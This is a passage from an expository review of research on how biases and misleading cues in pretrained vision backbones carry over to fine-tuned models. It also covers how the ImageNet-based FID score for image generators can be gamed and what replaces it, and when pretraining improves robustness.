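The third condition was a small number of target images. For earrings, the gender-trained backbone and the control had about the same gap once there were around 512 portraits. For eyebags, which are harder to see and more strongly correlated with gender, this took around 4,096 portraits. A network trained from scratch had a smaller gap than either but was less accurate until it had the full set of about 130,000 portraits.

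More data didn't always help. Increasing the number of images from 1,000 to 10,000 widened the difference between a gender-trained backbone and its control on a set of COCO photographs chosen because the objects in them strongly predicted gender. The link with gender may have been so useful in those photographs that training continued to reinforce it.

### Correcting the target data

Wang and Russakovsky next tried to reduce a pretrained backbone's bias while keeping its accuracy. They used existing backbones, including PyTorch's and MoCo, a network that learns without labels. In the eyebags task, women made up 20% of the people with eyebags in both the training and test data. The researchers then raised that share in the training data alone, either by swapping in different portraits while keeping the total at 1,024 or by giving more weight to some of the existing portraits.

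The table shows the results for MoCo, which had the highest accuracy and the largest gap. In every case, men received more of the false positives.

| Women's share of training portraits with eyebags | AUC, new portraits | Gap, new portraits | AUC, reweighting | Gap, reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.892 | 0.45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.886 | 0.34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.17 |

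Raising the share of women among the portraits showing eyebags from 20% to 30% cut the gap by about two fifths without lowering the AUC. With 500 such portraits, that means replacing about 50 of the men with women. Reweighting needs no new portraits but reduced the gap less. Fine-tuning on only 128 portraits required a larger change in the data.

The experiment doesn't separate inherited bias from bias learned during fine-tuning. The original target data linked eyebags with men, so part of the 0.46 gap would appear with almost any backbone. The experiment shows that changing the target data can reduce the total bias, which is what a developer cares about, but not how much of the reduction came from overwriting bias inherited from the backbone.

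The correction also worked on more varied photographs, though less consistently. The researchers fine-tuned on 5,000 COCO images, arranged so that chairs appeared mostly with men. When women's share of the chair pictures was 20%, a backbone pretrained on Places, a collection of scenes, had an AUC of 0.84 and a gap of 0.024. Raising that share to 40% left the AUC unchanged and reduced the gap to 0.002, though the original gap was small, so there was little bias to remove.

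### Objects that look different from place to place

A backbone can also be biased because it has seen only one form of an object, for example liquid soap in pump bottles but never bars of soap. Wang and Russakovsky simulated this with faces. For example, they treated blond and brown hair as two forms of one class, "light hair", and compared a backbone trained to recognise only blond hair with one trained to recognise only brown.

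Across 12 such pairs, the researchers fine-tuned on 128 portraits, with half of the positive examples showing each form. On each form, the backbone that had not trained on it scored an average of 0.124 lower in AUC than the one that had. With 1,024 portraits, the difference was 0.036.

They then raised the share of positive examples showing the missed form from 10% to 30%. With 128 portraits, this brought the disadvantaged backbone level with the other in 6 of the 12 pairs, and with 1,024 portraits, in 8.

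For a more realistic test, they fine-tuned networks on only 128 pictures to recognise 15 kinds of household object in Dollar Street. Of these pictures, 90% came from COCO, whose photographs are mostly from richer places, and 10% came from Dollar Street. An answer counted as correct if the right object was among the network's top five guesses. A backbone pretrained on ImageNet scored 8.4%, and one pretrained on GeoDE scored 13.1%. When 20% of the fine-tuning pictures came from Dollar Street, the ImageNet backbone scored 21.7%.

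Going from 10% to 20% adds about 13 pictures from Dollar Street, which would cost $14 at the price Ramaswamy and colleagues paid. For this task, adding them had a larger effect than replacing the backbone.

The scores are very low. If the networks had chosen among only 15 labels, five random guesses would have included the right one a third of the time. The networks must have had many more labels to choose from or learned very little, so the comparison is weak evidence about a system good enough to release. Wang and Russakovsky say their ImageNet data covered 200 kinds of object, so their backbone was probably not the standard download trained on 1,000 classes.

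The GeoDE backbone's advantage may not come entirely from geography. GeoDE and Dollar Street both contain ordinary pictures of things people own, whereas many ImageNet classes are animals. A backbone trained on everyday objects from one country might have some of the same advantage.

### Why the two groups reached different conclusions

Wang and Russakovsky think their results probably differ from Salman and colleagues' because of frozen layers. They trained every layer and describe their results as the most that fine-tuning can achieve. A developer who freezes the backbone can't assume the same correction will work.

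Freezing can't be the whole explanation, because the link between gender and age in Salman and colleagues' experiment also survived full fine-tuning on balanced portraits. The backbones' earlier training may matter more. Salman and colleagues first trained their network to recognise age, using data that rewarded it for treating men as old. The gender-trained backbone had learned to recognise gender but not to use it as a sign of eyebags.

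Salman and colleagues checked whether any inherited sensitivity to gender remained after a correction, while Wang and Russakovsky checked whether better target data reduced the total gap in errors. Both results can be true if new data removes most of a bias but leaves a small inherited part.

A developer can rebalance her data only against a cue that she knows about. Wang and Russakovsky knew that gender was the problem, had a gender label for every portrait and knew which group needed more examples. Salman and colleagues, however, were concerned with biases that a developer has no reason to look for.

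### Later comparisons

More recent work offers little evidence that pretraining generally makes a system less fair. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) compared networks pretrained on ImageNet with networks trained from scratch, using seven datasets that included Waterbirds and images of faces and skin conditions. They trained both kinds of network with the same range of settings and compared accuracy across groups, such as men and women or people with lighter and darker skin.

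ImageNet weights usually raised overall accuracy, especially on the smaller datasets, but did not consistently narrow the gap between groups. Tan and colleagues report that no group did worse and that the worst-off groups particularly benefited. A gap can stay the same while every group gains. For example, if accuracy rises from 70% to 78% for one group and from 80% to 88% for another, the difference is still 10 points.

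These gaps measure unequal performance, not reliance on a particular cue, and they also depend on training choices unrelated to ImageNet. On one dataset of people, changing only the optimiser (the rule that updates the weights) raised the average gap between men and women from 4.2 to 6.8 points.

*From Global to Local* found no consistent link between bias before and after adaptation. The experimenters connected each of ten CLIP backbones of similar accuracy to the same language model, froze both parts, and trained only a small network between them. Of 28 correlations between bias before and after adaptation, the strongest was 0.61, and none was statistically significant at the 0.05 level.

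With only ten backbones, such a test could easily miss a moderate link. But the average similarity between the systems' features rose from 0.940 to 0.994, which fits Wang and Russakovsky's finding that different backbones end up with similar bias after enough training on the same data. The bias scores also depended on the pictures. The backbone with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest gender bias on photographs of guitars.

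Researchers disagree about where developers should intervene. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* recommends reducing bias in the source network, citing work on language models where doing so reduced the bias passed on to later models. Wang and Russakovsky argue that it is better to start with the target dataset, because it is much smaller and the developer knows what harm the finished system could do. Some experiments with language models don't support their view. *From Global to Local* cites experiments in which changing the fine-tuning data affected only models without pretraining.

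Wang and Russakovsky changed one known bias at a time. They acknowledge that a real task probably has several, and that correcting one may conflict with correcting another. New portraits chosen to balance gender, for example, might come mostly from one country or show mostly young people.

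## ImageNet features in the scoring of generated images

Researchers who build image generators usually measure their progress with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a score that Martin Heusel and colleagues introduced in 2017. FID uses Inception-v3, a network trained to sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes, to measure how much a set of generated images differs from a set of real ones. Lower scores are better. Because researchers don't retrain this network, better training data can't correct its biases.

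FID puts all 2,048 of Inception-v3's features into a fixed formula, whether or not they are relevant to the images. It has no equivalent of the new head in frozen transfer, which can give a misleading feature a weight near zero.

### Computing the score

An evaluator usually generates 50,000 pictures, resizes them to 299 by 299 pixels, runs them through the network and records the features. She does the same with real pictures, normally from the generator's own training set. For each set she computes the average of every feature and a covariance matrix, which describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. These numbers define a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution in 2,048 dimensions. If μ_r and Σ_r are the averages and covariances for the real pictures, and μ_g and Σ_g those for the generated ones, then

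FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^(1/2)),

where Tr adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. The first term compares the averages and the second compares the spreads. With only one feature, whose standard deviations are σ_r and σ_g, the formula becomes

FID = (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)².

Suppose the pictures are portraits, some of the real ones taken in cars, and the feature responds to seat belts. On the real portraits, the feature has an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.6. On the generated ones, both are 0.2. The distance is (0.5 − 0.2)² + (0.6 − 0.2)² = 0.25. A generator could bring it to zero by drawing seat belts as often as they appear in the real portraits, even if its faces got no better. Lopsided eyes in the generated faces wouldn't change the score if no feature responded to them.

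The score also depends on how it is computed. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, scored one face generator at 5.30 with 50,000 real and 50,000 generated pictures, and at 11.65 with 5,000 of each. When they replaced the original copy of Inception-v3 with PyTorch's, which has different weights, the 5.30 fell to 3.69. A reader who didn't know about the switch could easily mistake the lower score for a better generator.

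### Seat belts and bow ties

Inception-v3's features come from the layer just before its ImageNet class predictions, so they correspond closely to ImageNet's classes. ImageNet has no class for people or faces, but the network still assigns every portrait to one of the ImageNet classes.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues mapped which parts of a picture affect FID most. They added one picture to a set of 49,999 and calculated how sensitive the score was to the features at each position on an 8-by-8 grid. The pictures came from a StyleGAN2 generator that they had trained on FFHQ, a collection of face photographs. The most sensitive regions were typically outside the face, where an object of the network's top ImageNet class would be, such as a seat belt, a bow tie or a mortarboard.

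ImageNet does have several cat classes, and on generated cats the sensitive regions were more often on the animal, although some background objects, such as washbasins, still mattered. To check the maps, the researchers added noise to half of each picture's pixels. FID rose more when the noise covered the regions the maps marked as important.

### Better scores from the same generator

If FID depends on such incidental objects, choosing pictures with the right mix of them should be enough to improve the score. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tested this without changing the generator. They counted how many real portraits Inception-v3 assigned to each ImageNet class, then kept generated portraits until each class had the same count as in the real set. FID fell from 5.30 to 4.70. Across five datasets, the reduction was about 10%.

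Next they tried to match all the features at once. They generated 250,000 candidate images and adjusted a weight for each to make FID as low as possible. They then drew 50,000 of them, using the weights as probabilities. For most datasets this cut FID by more than 60%. The last three columns of the table show how the same selection changed the distance measured with other networks' features, including those of SwAV, a network that learns without labels.

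| Subject | FID, random pictures | FID, selected pictures | Change with ResNet-50 | Change with SwAV | Change with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 5.30 | 1.78 | −37.0% | −12.7% | −4.3% |
| Cats | 8.25 | 3.05 | −41.8% | −9.4% | −10.7% |
| Cars | 5.65 | 2.11 | −33.1% | −10.0% | −5.4% |
| Places | 12.96 | 3.59 | −38.5% | −16.7% | −11.1% |
| Dogs | 10.25 | 5.92 | −17.1% | −5.8% | −4.9% |

The researchers saw no clear improvement in the pictures, although a 60% reduction would normally count as a major breakthrough. The pictures with the largest weights and those with the smallest both included realistic faces and visibly faulty ones, in roughly equal proportions.

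We'd expect FID to fall further than the other distances, because the selection minimised only FID. The ResNet-50 column is better evidence that ImageNet's classes are responsible. The selection didn't use ResNet-50's features, yet the distance measured with them fell by about a third or more on four of the five datasets, and ResNet-50 was trained on the same classes and labels as the network used for FID.

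The small changes in the CLIP column are weaker evidence that the pictures stayed the same, because Kynkäänniemi and colleagues used a small version of CLIP that agreed poorly with human judgements in a later comparison.

Changing the formula doesn't solve the problem. The Kernel Inception Distance (KID) uses the same features as FID but compares them without assuming they follow a Gaussian distribution, and KID still fell by 87.5% on the selected faces.

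### An ImageNet network on both sides

A generator can accidentally gain the same scoring advantage it would get from discarding four fifths of its pictures to improve its Inception-v3-based score. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator against a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell generated pictures from real ones. In Projected FastGAN, the discriminator uses a backbone pretrained on ImageNet.

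Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared Projected FastGAN with StyleGAN2 on faces, at a point where the two had similar FIDs and variety. Projected FastGAN's faces were much more distorted. People in an earlier study had also preferred StyleGAN2, and it scored better on the distance computed with CLIP features. The researchers think the ImageNet discriminator trained the generator to reproduce ImageNet-like details that improve FID. That's plausible, but the generators also differ in architecture, so the comparison doesn't isolate the discriminator's effect.

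They still consider FID dependable for following a single training run or tuning one generator's settings, but they warn about using it to compare generators with different designs or training. Researchers rely on such comparisons to decide which approach is ahead. They recommend confirming any gain with a network that was not trained on ImageNet.

### Asking people which pictures are real

For *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023), Stein, Cresswell and colleagues collected 207,000 judgements from more than 1,000 paid participants. Participants saw one picture at a time and had to say whether it was real or generated. The generated pictures came from 41 generators trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet, FFHQ or photographs of bedrooms. The researchers considered a generator more realistic the more often participants mistook its pictures for real ones.

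Diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture in many small steps, fooled people most often on three of the four datasets and did about as well as GANs on faces. FID still often gave GANs the better score. Outside CIFAR-10, none of the common scores based on Inception-v3 correlated strongly with how often the images fooled people.

FID also rewards variety, which a person can't judge from one picture. Stein and colleagues therefore measured the variety within each ImageNet class to check whether the diffusion models had scored badly because their pictures were repetitive. GigaGAN's pictures were less varied than those of most diffusion models, yet its FID was better.

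The researchers then kept the Fréchet formula but replaced the backbone. Distances based on DINOv2, MAE and a large version of CLIP agreed with human judgments far better. A ConvNeXt network trained on a larger labelled version of ImageNet had the same narrow focus on one object as Inception-v3, so more classes and a newer design were not enough to broaden that focus.

They recommend DINOv2 because its sensitivity maps usually covered both the main objects and the structure of the whole picture, while CLIP's maps concentrated on the main objects and MAE's on textures and shapes. This reason depends on an opinion about which parts of a picture should matter. The DINOv2 distance also favours realism over variety. One diffusion model still scored very well when set to produce less varied pictures. Nor can the distance detect when a generator copies its training pictures.

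### Captions instead of classes

*Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2024) proposes CMMD, which replaces FID's backbone with CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images, and FID's formula with a distance called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

One objection to FID's Gaussian assumption is that two very different sets can have the same average and spread. Suppose a feature equals 1 in half of the real pictures and 3 in the other half. In the generated pictures, it equals 2 in three quarters, 0 in an eighth and 4 in an eighth. Both sets have an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so the FID for that feature is zero. When researchers tested whether Inception-v3's features for 30,000 COCO photographs followed a Gaussian distribution, all three statistical tests rejected that assumption.

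MMD compares pictures in pairs. The similarity of two lists of features x and y is

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²),

which is 1 if they are identical and near 0 if they are far apart. Here σ is a fixed constant that determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. The squared distance is the average similarity between pairs of real pictures, plus the average between pairs of generated ones, minus twice the average between a real and a generated picture. CMMD multiplies the result by 1,000.

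To compare FID and CMMD, Jayasumana and colleagues used Google's Muse, which draws a picture from a written prompt and refines it in steps. They tested the full version against one that stopped refining early. For each of 1,633 prompts, three people looked at a picture from each version. They preferred the full version for 92.5% of the prompts and the early version for 6.9%. Lower is better on both scores. The early version had the better FID (18.42 against 21.40), while the full version had the better CMMD (0.721 against 0.951). The researchers also scrambled a fifth of the codes from which a decoder rebuilds the full version's pictures. This visibly damaged the pictures, but their FID improved from 21.40 to 18.02.

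This comparison involves only two versions of one generator, and people judged pictures made from different prompts than the ones used for the scores. CMMD also changes both the features and the distance, so its success could come from either. But KID, which applies MMD to Inception-v3's features, also gave the wrong version the better score. Stein and colleagues found that Fréchet and kernel distances ranked generators almost identically when they used the same backbone. The features are therefore probably the larger problem.

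### What the replacements inherit

DINOv2 and CLIP did not learn to classify images into ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so they do not have that reason to respond to seat belts in portraits. Their features still depend on how they were trained. Stein and colleagues suggest that CLIP concentrates on the main objects because captions rarely describe texture or fine detail. Li and colleagues showed that CLIP also responds to the carton watermark, so a CLIP-based score might be sensitive to watermarks.

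The mismatch is larger for specialised pictures. *M3-Score* (2026), a paper on generated radiology images, argues that CLIP lacks the medical knowledge to judge anatomy and signs of disease because it learned from natural images. *CLUE* (2025) instead adapted the scoring network, using an Inception-v3 fine-tuned on real eardrum pictures to score generated ones. Fine-tuning may make the features more relevant, but the resulting scores are not comparable with those from the standard network.

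*TRIG* (2026) points out that the usual replacements are general-purpose backbones, none of which learned its features specifically for texture. *APEX* (2026) describes the Fréchet Wavelet Distance, which avoids learned features by breaking pictures into simple wave patterns but keeps the Gaussian assumption.

Some of FID's errors would remain with any backbone. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* compared six sets of real pictures and found that FID can get worse as the generated pictures improve, particularly when the real pictures are very diverse. The finding held with other feature spaces and distances.

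### The scores in use in 2025 and 2026

Despite these criticisms, FID remains the standard. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, call it the de facto score for image generation, and *M3-Score* calls it the most often reported score for medical images. Many papers now add other scores. *Tortoise and Hare Guidance* (2025), a method for speeding up diffusion models, reports FID alongside CMMD, ImageReward (a model trained on human preferences), and a CLIP measure of how well pictures match their prompts. *MRI Image Generation Based on Text Prompts* (2025) computes FID with both Inception-v3 and CLIP.

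FID is now almost uninformative on ImageNet itself. Yang and colleagues measured an FID of 1.68 between ImageNet's validation and training photographs. Several recent generators score below 1.3, a better score than the real photographs got. But when 17 people compared grids of pictures, they preferred the real photographs to those of every generator in the test.

The same researchers trained a generator directly to lower the Fréchet distance for one backbone at a time. They also measured each result with CLIP, which they had not used in training. The last column shows the generator's CLIP distance divided by that of the validation photographs, so the photographs score 1.

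| Backbone used in the extra training | FID | CLIP ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.31 | 23.30 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.81 | 21.07 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 15.83 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 13.19 |
| SigLIP2 | 7.71 | 10.84 |

Training on Inception-v3's features cut FID by three quarters but hardly changed the CLIP ratio. Training on the other three backbones' features made FID worse, though Yang and colleagues judged that the resulting images had better object structure. SigLIP2's lead may be partly due to its similarity to CLIP, since both learned from images and text.

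Yang and colleagues propose averaging such ratios over six backbones, including Inception-v3, DINOv2 and CLIP. *AdvFD* (2026), a later method for training generators, uses the same six. A generator is less likely to score well on the average by accident, but Yang and colleagues warn that the measure still has blind spots and doesn't replace human judgement.

### How a biased score affects what gets built

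Researchers use FID to choose between versions of their own generator as well as to compare it with others, so a bias in Inception-v3 can influence a design long before anyone publishes it. Yang and colleagues deliberately optimised a generator to an extreme degree for good scores on Inception-v3. Its FID improved from 3.31 to 2.09, but its images developed unnatural colours and obvious flaws.

Jayasumana and colleagues worry that researchers could reject good ideas too early because of a poor FID. Neither their paper nor the one by Stein and colleagues identifies a case, but such cases would be hard to detect because abandoned methods are seldom published. Diffusion models spread widely even though FID underrated them. A less prominent method with the same disadvantage might not have attracted enough attention for anyone to run a human comparison.

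## When pretraining reduces reliance on misleading cues

The alternatives to ImageNet weights can also lead to shortcuts. A network trained from scratch on a few hundred pictures will use any misleading cue they contain, often because it has too little data to learn anything better. Whether ImageNet pretraining looks harmful therefore depends on what it is compared with.

Suppose the orchard developer builds three versions of her leaf app from the same photographs. Most photographs of scabbed leaves have captions, and those of healthy leaves don't. In the shifted test, only the photographs of healthy leaves have captions. The accuracies below, in percent, are invented.

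| Starting weights | Matched test | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 70 | 50 |
| ImageNet | 96 | 65 |
| Another backbone | 96 | 80 |

On the shifted test, the ImageNet version scores 15 points higher than the one with random weights and 15 points lower than the one with the other backbone. ImageNet looks worse than random weights if we compare the drop between the two tests, which is 31 points for ImageNet and 20 for random weights. But the network with random weights had less accuracy to lose. The CT scan results in *Source Matters* are a real example of this ambiguity, since ImageNet weights did worse than RadImageNet weights but about as well as random ones.

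### Wrong labels and rare classes

In 2018, Kaiming He and colleagues showed that object detectors trained from scratch on COCO could match pretrained ones if trained for long enough, even with a tenth of the data. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, accepted that result for ordinary accuracy but found that pretraining had large benefits for robustness and uncertainty estimates. They pretrained networks on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, then fine-tuned every layer on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

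In one experiment, researchers replaced a share of the training labels with random ones, varying the share from none to all. On CIFAR-10, the error on correctly labelled test pictures averaged 28.7% across these levels for networks trained from scratch and 15.9% for pretrained ones. A network that starts from random weights needs long training, which gives it time to memorise the wrong labels. The pretrained network needed only 10 passes through the data, compared with 100 for the network trained from scratch.

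In another experiment, the largest CIFAR-10 class had 5,000 training pictures and the smallest had 250. Pretraining cut the error on the smaller classes from 26.0% to 8.8%, while the best of three methods designed for classes of unequal size reached 21.7%. On CIFAR-100, pretraining also reduced the typical gap between a network's confidence and its actual accuracy from 13.3 percentage points to 3.6.

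ImageNet and CIFAR-10 share many subjects, so Hendrycks and colleagues repeated some tests after removing 153 related classes from ImageNet. The average error with wrong labels was 14.5%, slightly lower than before, so the benefit didn't depend on pretraining on the same animals and vehicles.

None of these experiments included a misleading cue. The one on unequal classes comes closest, because shortcuts also fail on rare pictures, such as the blond men in CelebA. But a rare class has its own label that the network is trained to predict, while a rare group within a class does not.

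Hendrycks and colleagues found that pretraining made networks substantially more robust to adversarial perturbations only when it included suitable adversarial images. This kind of pretraining raised accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 45.8% to 57.4%. Their results fit those of Zhang and colleagues, who found that ordinary ImageNet weights make a network easier to fool.

### Waterbirds with different backbones

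In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested misleading cues and tried to separate the backbone's part in a failure from the head's. They fine-tuned each network in the usual way, then replaced its head with one trained on held-out pictures, with equal numbers from every group. In Waterbirds, that meant as many water birds over land as over water. If the new head does well on the worst group, the features must contain enough information about the bird, even if the old head failed on that group.

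The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, in percent. ImageNet-22K is the larger collection that includes ImageNet-1K.

| Backbone | Original head | New head, balanced pictures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-1K, fine-tuned | 68.9 | 91.1 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-1K, frozen | – | 88.2 |
| ConvNeXt Large, ImageNet-22K then 1K, fine-tuned | 88.9 | 97.2 |
| ConvNeXt Large, ImageNet-22K, frozen | – | 94.0 |

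A better backbone raised worst-group accuracy by 20 points without any correction to the head. Even the ordinary ResNet-50, whose backbone had never trained on Waterbirds, reached 88.2% once its head was retrained on balanced pictures. That is close to the 90.7% that Izmailov and colleagues measured for Sagawa and colleagues' method, which uses group labels throughout training. The ResNet-50 did poorly with its original head mostly because that head relied on the background.

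A ResNet-50 that started from random weights did poorly on Waterbirds, even with a balanced head, and also on satellite photographs. It trailed pretrained networks by much less on CelebA, which has about 34 times as many training pictures as Waterbirds. Among ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet, those trained with labels did slightly better than those trained without them.

Waterbirds scores make these backbones look better than they are, because many of the benchmark's species are classes in ImageNet-22K. Fine-tuning the ConvNeXt backbone pretrained on that collection raised its score only from 94.0% to 94.3%. Izmailov and colleagues warn against using Waterbirds as the main measure of what a network has learned. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) also describes Waterbirds and two similar benchmarks as relatively close to the pretraining data.

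Better backbones helped less on CelebA when the head was left uncorrected. The highest worst-group accuracy was 51%, from a ResNet-101 pretrained on ImageNet-1K, although a much larger ConvNeXt had higher average accuracy. Balancing the head raised worst-group accuracy from 44.0% to 89.4% even with a ResNet-50. The features could distinguish blond men from other men, but ordinary fine-tuning did little to make the head use that distinction.

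### New kinds of image and biased target data

In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) propose that pretraining can help a network cope with pictures unlike any in the target data, but doesn't correct a bias in those data.

Suppose a network learns to tell cats from dogs using daylight photographs. Night photographs lie outside the range of this training data, and a pretrained network may handle them better because it has already learned features that work in poor light. Now suppose instead that 90% of the training cats are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors, and that the test reverses these proportions. The network has seen every combination of animal and setting, so it fails only because it has learned to rely on the setting. Cohen-Wang and colleagues argue that pretraining doesn't help with this second kind of failure.

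They measure the benefit with a score called effective robustness:

effective robustness = shifted accuracy − shifted accuracy expected from matched accuracy.

The expected value comes from a trend fitted to networks trained from scratch. If such networks usually score 64% on the shifted leaf test when their matched accuracy is 96%, the ImageNet version's 65% gives it an effective robustness of 1 point, and the other backbone's 80% gives it 16 points.

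This benefit varies greatly between tests. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared 55 pretrained networks, all fine-tuned on ImageNet, with 78 trained on ImageNet from scratch. Some of the pretrained networks had a large advantage on sketches of the ImageNet classes. On ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs that closely resembles the original, none had an effective robustness above 1.80 points, not even the largest, which had a billion parameters and had trained on two billion captioned pictures.

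Their theoretical argument uses a linear classifier fitted by gradient descent. If the loss has a minimum and the target pictures leave some directions unused, the final weights are

w = w* + (the part of the starting weights orthogonal to every target picture),

where w* depends only on the target data. This is the same geometry that Salman and colleagues used to explain the leftover watermark weight. Pretraining makes no difference on a picture that combines only patterns found in the target data. On other pictures it can, and an inherited weight may help if it responds to something useful for recognising animals at night instead of to a watermark.

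To test the rule on deep networks, the researchers altered ImageNet, their target data. In one version, they tinted every picture by mixing in 25% of a colour. The colour matched the class in half of the training pictures and was random in the other half and in the test pictures. In another version, half of the classes were four times as common as the others in training, and the test set reversed this imbalance. Transformers pretrained with CLIP or a more conventional method had almost no effective robustness on either version. Their effective robustness was substantial when the tint appeared only in the test pictures, and when the test pictures were upside down.

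The results on unaltered pictures are less clear. Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to sort three existing test sets into familiar pictures, which could have come from ImageNet, and unfamiliar ones, which couldn't. In two of the sets, one of sketches and one of paintings, cartoons and other renditions, pretraining helped more with the unfamiliar pictures. But only 162 of more than 50,000 sketches were classed as familiar, so the comparison for sketches rests on a small sample. In the third set, ImageNet-V2, the classifier labeled 8,080 of the 10,000 pictures unfamiliar, yet pretraining hardly helped on those. The researchers suggest that these pictures are harder rather than new in kind. If so, the classifier can't reliably identify the pictures on which pretraining should help.

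### Applying the rule to inherited cues

If a cue never appears in the target data, the starting weights determine how the network responds to it. The rule therefore identifies where pretraining can matter, but not whether it helps. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix, citing Salman and colleagues' work on tennis balls as a case where pretraining gives the network a harmful starting point for unfamiliar pictures.

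A cue that does appear in the target data seems not to fit the rule. In *Source Matters*, the tag was in the training scans, yet ImageNet and RadImageNet weights gave very different results. This may be because of how cues were combined in the training data. If every scabbed leaf has both spots and a caption and every healthy leaf has neither, a classifier can fit the photographs equally well using the spots, the caption or both, and pretraining influences how much it relies on each.

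But if the training set also includes one scabbed leaf without a caption, a linear classifier that has to score every scabbed leaf 1 must give the caption a weight of 0 and the spots a weight of 1, wherever training starts. In *Source Matters*, no healthy training scan had the added tag, so the starting weights could still affect the prediction for a healthy scan that did.

Deep networks need more than one exception, because they can memorise a single odd picture, or training can stop before it has much effect. In the tint experiment, pretraining did provide some effective robustness when 90% of the training pictures had the tint of their class. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that pretrained networks can learn more from the few exceptions. Waterbirds has very few water birds over land, so it probably belongs with these cases. That would help explain why the choice of backbone matters so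 much there.

The two groups also measure different things. Izmailov and colleagues report worst-group accuracy, which tends to rise when a network gets better at recognising birds in general. Effective robustness subtracts the gain that usually comes with higher matched accuracy, but that gain still helps a developer who wants fewer mistakes on rare birds.

### Sixty-four portraits

If pretraining and corrected target data solve different problems, a developer should benefit from using both. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this with satellite photographs. They trained on pictures from 2002 to 2012 and tested on the worst-performing region in pictures from 2016 and 2017. Starting from CLIP weights and refitting the head on data balanced by region each helped. The two changes corrected errors on mostly different pictures, and together they helped more than either alone.

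The researchers then tried a very small corrected dataset. In CelebA, 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, so gender is a misleading cue for hair colour. They took portraits of women and used an image-editing program to make a copy of each with the opposite hair colour, keeping only the changes inside the hair region. The two images in each pair differed only in hair colour, so neither age nor hairstyle could predict the label.

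A CLIP network fine-tuned on 64 of these pictures had high average accuracy and was much more robust than the same network fine-tuned on all of CelebA. Networks trained from scratch on the edited pictures were also robust, but they needed many more pictures to reach similar accuracy. The edited set included only women, and the networks trained from scratch were worse than the pretrained one at generalizing to men.

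The result may not carry over to an ImageNet ResNet-50. The experimenters used the written class names "blond" and "non-blond" to initialise CLIP as a working classifier, so training on the 64 portraits only had to adjust a distinction CLIP could already make. An ImageNet backbone has no classification head for hair colour and would probably need more pictures.

### Which source pictures provide the benefit

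In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) varied the pretraining data to find out what makes a fine-tuned network robust. They fine-tuned networks on iWildCam to identify 182 animal species in photographs from automatic cameras. The shifted test set has photographs from cameras in other places, so its backgrounds are new. Earlier work had found that ImageNet pretraining gives a large gain in effective robustness on this task.

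The number of source pictures mattered most. Pretraining on 25,000 ImageNet photographs already made the networks clearly more robust than training from scratch on the 129,000 camera pictures, but pretraining on 5,000 gave no benefit. With the total fixed at 60,000, using a quarter as many classes with four times as many pictures in each made no difference.

Networks pretrained only on ImageNet's objects were as robust as networks pretrained only on its animals, even though the task was to recognise animals. Merging the 1,000 classes into 232 reduced robustness slightly, and pretraining on even five very broad classes was better than no pretraining. Computer-generated fractals helped less than photographs, even when there were ten times as many fractals.

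This is encouraging for anyone who wants to clean up a source dataset. If the benefit comes from pretraining on many natural pictures of almost any kind, removing the watermarked cartons from ImageNet should barely reduce it. Ramanujan and colleagues didn't test that, and they worked mainly with one target task.

### Newer backbones

Much of the research on misleading cues still starts from the older weights. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), for example, follows earlier work in using a pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, CelebA and other image datasets.

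*DINOv3* (2025) compares frozen backbones more broadly, with each head trained on ImageNet. DINOv3 was 13 points more accurate than DINOv2 on ObjectNet, a set of household objects in unusual positions and settings, and 10 points more accurate on artistic renditions. It also did better than SigLIP 2 on ObjectNet. These tests mostly use new kinds of pictures, for which Cohen-Wang and colleagues' rule predicts a benefit. They don't measure what happens when the target data link a cue to the label.

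For that, the recent evidence comes in separate pieces:

- *A²* (2026) used training pictures in which every cat was indoors and every dog outdoors, then reversed this in the test. Worst-group accuracy was 56.0% with the smallest DINOv2 backbone, 79.2% with one about 14 times the size, and 76.8% with the largest.
- *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) tested networks that match pictures to written class names, without any fine-tuning. It used CelebA and UrbanCars, and its title gives the conclusion.
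- *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports 88.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for a CLIP backbone with an existing correction method. In a separate test on vehicles, its results with SigLIP 2 were consistent with those for CLIP.

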